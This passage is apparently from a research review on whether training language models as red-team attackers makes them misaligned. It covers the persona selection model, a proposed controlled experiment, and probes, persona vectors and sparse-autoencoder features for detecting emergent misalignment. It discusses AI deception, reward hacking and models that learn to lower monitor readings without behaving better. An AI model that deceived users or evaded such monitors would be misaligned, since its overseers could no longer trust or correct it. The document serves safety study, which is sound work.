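A model that becomes a better defender through self-play may still behave badly in unrelated settings. The safety tests mostly measure whether it refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones, but emergent misalignment shows up in replies to questions that give the model nothing to refuse, such as what it would wish for. Self-play also rewards the same weights for deception under one set of instructions and for safe answers under another. The model might keep these behaviours separate, or it might show some of the attacker's habits when a customer's message resembles the attacker's instructions.

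Even if a model behaved safely after Self-RedTeam training, that wouldn't show that other attackers are safe, because half of the training rewards safe behaviour. Liu and colleagues trained a model only to attack, but left it out of their main safety comparison.

### What the persona selection model predicts

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that connects these results. The theory holds that a language model first learns to imitate many kinds of people and characters from its training text. Later training refines one of them, the Assistant, which is the character users talk to. Training on an example makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer to that prompt, so one can predict the example's effect by asking what sort of character that is.

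The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule, in which

*P*(character | prompt, answer) ∝ *P*(answer | prompt, character) × *P*(character)

Suppose a malicious programmer would slip a flaw into somebody's code half the time, and an honest one would do so by mistake 1% of the time. A flawed program then makes the odds that the programmer is malicious 50 times higher. If a teacher asks for a flawed example and both programmers would provide one 90% of the time, the flawed code leaves those odds unchanged. This invented example shows why the same code could have such different effects.

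The theory predicts that an attacker model trained to deceive people for no stated reason will become a more deceptive assistant. A model whose instructions describe an authorised test should change much less, because an honest security tester would write the same attacks. An attacker rewarded for breaking the test's rules should be riskier than one that follows them, since an honest tester wouldn't cheat. OpenAI gives no reward for invalid attacks, which might therefore protect GPT-Red's character as well as the quality of its attacks.

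The theory also suggests that it matters whether the model writes as the user or as the Assistant. A simulator such as UserLM-8b learns to write the user's messages, and the Assistant is a different character in the same dialogue. Training a model to write a fraudster's messages as the user should therefore affect the Assistant less than training it to write them as its own replies. Many attacker models write their attacks as replies to an instruction, which would be riskier.

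Marks and colleagues say they are unsure how complete the theory is, and some results are hard to explain with it. For example, it isn't obvious what kind of person likes out-of-tune recorder solos, or why that person would be malicious. A theory is hard to test if one can find a suitable character to explain any result afterwards. The instruction never to adopt unexpected characters is also a problem for the theory, because it should have made the Hitler persona less likely. In that case, shared words seem to have mattered more than meaning. The experiment is therefore still needed to test the predictions.

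### A direct test of attacker training

No published study seems to have trained a model as an attacker or malicious user and then tested how it behaves as an ordinary assistant, though a brief search could easily miss one. Studies that built attacker models mostly measured how well those models attack.

A direct test would start with several copies of one model and give each the same amount of training:

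1. attacks, with instructions that describe an authorised test;
2. the same attacks, with no explanation;
3. the same attacks, written as the user's messages;
4. harmless rewrites of harmless requests, in the same format;
5. self-play in both roles;
6. the defender's role alone.

The copy trained on harmless rewrites is the most important control. If it also became ruder or less accurate, the cause would be fine-tuning in general, and only the difference between it and the attackers would count as an effect of the hostile role. Comparing the first two copies would show whether the explanation helps. A further round could train the attacker with reinforcement learning instead of on collected attacks, to see whether an attacker that finds its own tricks changes in the same way.

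Each copy would then answer ordinary questions that don't mention attacks. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues is a good starting point. It covers eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery, with 3,202 test items, and it measures refusals and general ability separately so that a damaged model isn't counted as a malicious one. They found that models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. The benchmark also leaves out questions on the subject of the training. For a model trained as an attacker, that means leaving out prompts that ask for persuasion or jailbreaks, because writing deceptive text in response to them is the skill it learned.

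A second set of tests would repeat the questions with cues from the training, such as a mention of a security test, the attacker's usual output format, or an instruction not to attack anyone. A third set would give the model an ordinary job, such as handling refunds, and check whether it lies to customers when lying would save the company money.

The test would need many answers, because even a low rate of misaligned answers can matter in a widely used product. If a model gave 800 answers without a misaligned one, its true rate could still be almost 0.4%, or almost 4,000 in a million. The test would also need several training runs for each copy, because results can vary widely between runs. In the Hitler experiment, a single harmless instruction about being funny produced the persona in 0% of replies from some runs and 90% from others. Domingues and colleagues used only one run for each combination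 of model and data.

If only training on unexplained attacks led to misbehaviour, clear instructions during training might be enough protection. If the properly instructed attacker misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned security testing, a developer could keep using it as an attacker but shouldn't let it answer customers, because some of them will ask about security.

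## Measurements inside models that play hostile or unfamiliar roles

An attacker model could pass every behavioural test its developer thought of and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training. Researchers therefore also examine the model's internal activity, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer while processing text. A change in how the model handles truth or malice may be visible there before it affects an answer.

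The simplest tool for this is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads one property from the activity. To build one for truth, a researcher gives the model statements already labelled true or false and records the activity *h* at one layer. The researcher then fits a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that the score

*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. The weights define a "truth direction", and a new statement scores higher the further its activity lies along it.

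### Fifteen historical characters

Sturgeon and colleagues used a probe to test whether a model that talks like a character such as Darwin also starts to represent that character's mistakes as true. Ten of the 15 characters were real people, such as Ada Lovelace and Richard Nixon, and five were types, such as a Victorian spiritualist. For each character, a model wrote 120 false statements that the character would have believed and 120 false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. One statement that Darwin would have believed was that light waves travel through the aether.

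The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B these roles in four ways:

- a prompt describing the character's identity, period, manner and knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers about the character's life, without the character's name;
- role fine-tuning on 300 answers in character;
- character training, in which the model learns to prefer answers that fit a written account of the character's worldview, then trains on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

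For comparison, they also trained a model on bad medical advice until it showed emergent misalignment. That model had no historical role.

When asked for details such as its name and birthplace, the model answered in character every time with the role prompt and 98.4% of the time after role fine-tuning. A failure to play the role therefore can't explain a small internal change.

The probe learned from 800 true and 800 false factual statements. Sturgeon and colleagues rescaled its scores so that the average false statement scored 0 and the average true one scored 1:

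(*s* − *s*_false) / (*s*_true − *s*_false)

On this scale, a shift of 0.05 moves a statement a twentieth of the way from typical falsehood to typical truth.

In the challenge test, the researchers tell the model that many experts disagree with a false claim, to see whether it stands by the claim. In another test, they ask a question whose answer depends on the claim, to see whether the model reasons from it.

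| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Shift towards "true" | What the shift measures | Claims defended | Claims used in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role fine-tuning | 0.05 | Rise for the character's false beliefs | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.124 | Rise for those beliefs, minus the rise for falsehoods the character would reject | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | Rise for claims that deny atrocities or praise those responsible | 56% | 82% |

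### What the three shifts can support

The three shifts measure different things, so their sizes aren't directly comparable. The 0.124 also comes from layer 30, which is a questionable choice because a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-format statements around that depth. The probe worked well at layer 56, where the gap for character training was 0.201 and the corresponding gap for role fine-tuning was close to zero, so character training still had the larger effect.

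Another comparison in the same study gives the opposite order. Using apparently unscaled scores, the gap at layer 56 was 0.86 for a prompt alone, 0.93 for role fine-tuning and 0.56 for character training. The prompt lowered scores for all kinds of statements, including true ones, but lowered them less for the character's own beliefs. A large gap of this kind therefore doesn't mean that the model has started to represent the aether as real.

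The amount of training doesn't explain the effect of the bad medical advice. When Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, the shift was 0.17 and the model defended 3.3% of its claims. When they trained it on the same number of bad medical answers, the shift was 0.44 and the model defended 45.8% of its claims. The 0.44 is hard to reconcile with the 0.28 in the main result, which also comes from a Llama model trained on the full set of bad advice.

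None of the characters was hostile. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge that the probe may track how plausible or likely a statement sounds rather than anything like belief.

Truth probes are also poor detectors of malice in red-teaming, because a model could become thoroughly malicious without any change in its truth scores. A fraudster who sells imaginary insurance, for example, knows that it doesn't exist.

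### Where the probe and the answers disagree

For the role-fine-tuned models, the probe and the challenge test broadly agree, even on individual statements. The models defended about 7% of statements whose probe score was one standard deviation below the mean and 27% of statements whose score was one standard deviation above. The correlation is weak (0.21) but appears for 14 of the 15 characters.

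For the misaligned Llama model, both measures were high on average, but they varied differently across types of claim. The shift was largest for claims about atrocities and almost zero for plain factual errors, such as putting Paris in Germany, while the model defended false claims of every kind at high rates. Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as general rigidity, but the rigidity was uneven, since the model stood by true statements less often (35%) than false ones (56%).

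The two measures differ most clearly for character training. It made Llama defend false claims slightly more often than emergent misalignment did, but with a smaller internal shift. The pattern was similar in Qwen3 8B, where the defence rate was 42% after character training and 43% after emergent misalignment, but the shifts were 0.089 and 0.15. Someone who ran only the challenge test would conclude that both kinds of training had changed the model equally deeply.

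Character training made Llama deny modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This suggests that the training did more than teach the model to stand by what its character says, though that may be most of its effect. The training also changed the model's truth direction. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was 0.40, where 1 would mean no change. Using the original model's probe reduced the layer-56 gap from 0.201 to about 0.04, and recalibrating that probe on the trained model raised the gap to 0.39. Anyone tracking a model through training would have to check that the probe still works.

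### Persona vectors

Malice needs a measure of its own. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced one in 2025, the persona vector, which is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe how to find one:

1. Prompt the model to answer the same questions once as a malicious character and once as a harmless one.
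2. Have a judge model discard answers that are incoherent or don't show the intended trait.
3. Average the internal activity over each set of answers and subtract one average from the other.

The result is

*v* = mean activity (malicious) − mean activity (harmless)

Researchers can steer a model by adding a multiple of *v* to its activity while it writes, which should make its answers more malicious, or by subtracting it, which should make them less so. They can also monitor a model by measuring how far its activity lies along *v* before and after training. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues found that such vectors predict and control the personality changes that narrow fine-tuning produces. The proposed explanation is that training can fit the examples efficiently by moving the model along a direction it already has, which agrees with the persona selection model.

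Later work supports the claim that vectors can steer a model's traits. *PERSONA* (2026) found that vectors for ordinary personality traits strengthened or suppressed those traits as intended. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted a vector for "evil" from OLMo-3 7B after only 0.22% of its initial training, and vectors extracted that early could still steer the finished model. Neither study tested whether a vector can predict the effects of training a model to attack.

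Refusals can also interfere with these measurements. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, tried to find vectors for 53 traits in two open models. One of them, gpt-oss-20b, refused to write any malicious examples, so the standard procedure had nothing to average. A vector from a modified version of the model did steer the original, which suggests that a model can refuse to display a trait and still have a direction for it. Zeng et al. didn't compare this vector with random vectors of the same size, so some of the effect might come from any disturbance of that size. A helpful-only attacker would probably write the examples.

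### Unfamiliar roles and malicious ones

A role can be far from a model's usual behaviour without being harmful. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the activity of three open models as they played 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. They defined an axis from the average role to the default assistant persona.

One experiment tested whether distance from the default predicts harm. A model played a role in one turn and was asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply lay from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far away, so a monitor based on distance alone would rate them about the same, even though the demon gave more harmful replies.

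Ordinary conversations can also move a model away from its default assistant persona. Lu and colleagues had other models play users with different backgrounds. Coding and writing tasks kept the target models close to the assistant persona, while emotional conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved them away. Keeping a model's activity within its normal range on the axis reduced harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%, with no loss on the capability tests. This could protect a target model, but it would presumably interfere with an attacker model's ability to play its role.

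### Persona features

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used a sparse autoencoder rather than choosing a trait in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature has its own direction, so researchers can steer the model with it.

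"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" compared GPT-4o's activity on 44 test questions before and after training on bad advice, and ranked 2.1 million features by how much their activation had increased. It then steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment. The strongest, which the paper calls the "toxic persona" feature, responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned versions. Several of the other nine features concern sarcasm.

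The toxic persona feature may give an early warning of misalignment. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the main misalignment test. Misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Each model was trained on a different mixture, so the experiment doesn't show that the feature rises before misalignment appears within a single training run. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks provides better evidence. It also scored 0% on the main test, but the feature was more active and the model was more deceptive on other tests.

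When Wang and colleagues rewarded a helpful-only version of o3-mini for bad answers, it became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained version. This matters for attacker models, which often start as helpful-only models and are trained by reinforcement learning. An attacker trained for an authorised test may become less misaligned, because the bad answers in the study had no legitimate purpose.

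### One direction for misalignment, or several

A monitor would be simpler to build if all misaligned models shared one internal direction. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reviews evidence for this from Soligo and colleagues, who found very similar directions in models trained on different bad data. Removing one such direction at every layer cut misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. Removing it from just the change training made to the weights only reduced them to 13%, so the direction may mostly reflect downstream effects of that change.

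*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports a counterexample from two versions of OLMo-3.1 32B, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing a direction found in the insecure-code model from the medical model increased misalignment, while removing the medical model's own direction reduced it. A direction found in one kind of misaligned model may therefore be a poor guide to an attacker model, which is trained differently from both.

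### Watching an attacker model during training

A developer could measure an attacker model's internal activity along directions for malice and deceit before training, then repeat the measurement at regular intervals. A copy trained on harmless rewrites of the training data would show how much fine-tuning of any kind changes the measurement.

The measurements should use ordinary questions unrelated to attacks. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature responds strongly to jailbreaks that assign a persona, so it would probably be active whenever the attacker wrote such a jailbreak. A second set of questions could mention security testing, as in the behavioural tests.

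No published example of monitoring an attacker this way has come to light, but developers may do it privately. The nearest work concerns reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that tracking outputs isn't enough to detect emergent misalignment during training. It cites a method that treats unusual internal activity as an early sign of reward hacking.

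The survey also warns that reinforcement learning may work against efforts to monitor the model being trained. The danger is probably greatest if the developer adds the reading to the reward, since the model could then learn to lower the reading without behaving better. Long training is another difficulty. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after brief fine-tuning, and expect longer training may require other tools.

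If the reading rose, the developer might try preventative steering, which adds the trait's vector during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards, so that fine-tuning does less to encode the trait in the weights. The idea resembles inoculation prompting. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, used it against hallucination in Qwen2.5-7B. The model's hallucination score fell from over 96% to 77%, and as a side effect, the share of HarmBench requests that drew a harmful reply fell from 72.3% to 4.4%. On Llama 3.1 8B, steering against flattery raised that share from 8.2% to 11.9%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the study didn't test a vector for malice. A drop in harmful replies could be a problem when training an attacker, because a model that starts refusing harmful requests may also stop writing attacks.
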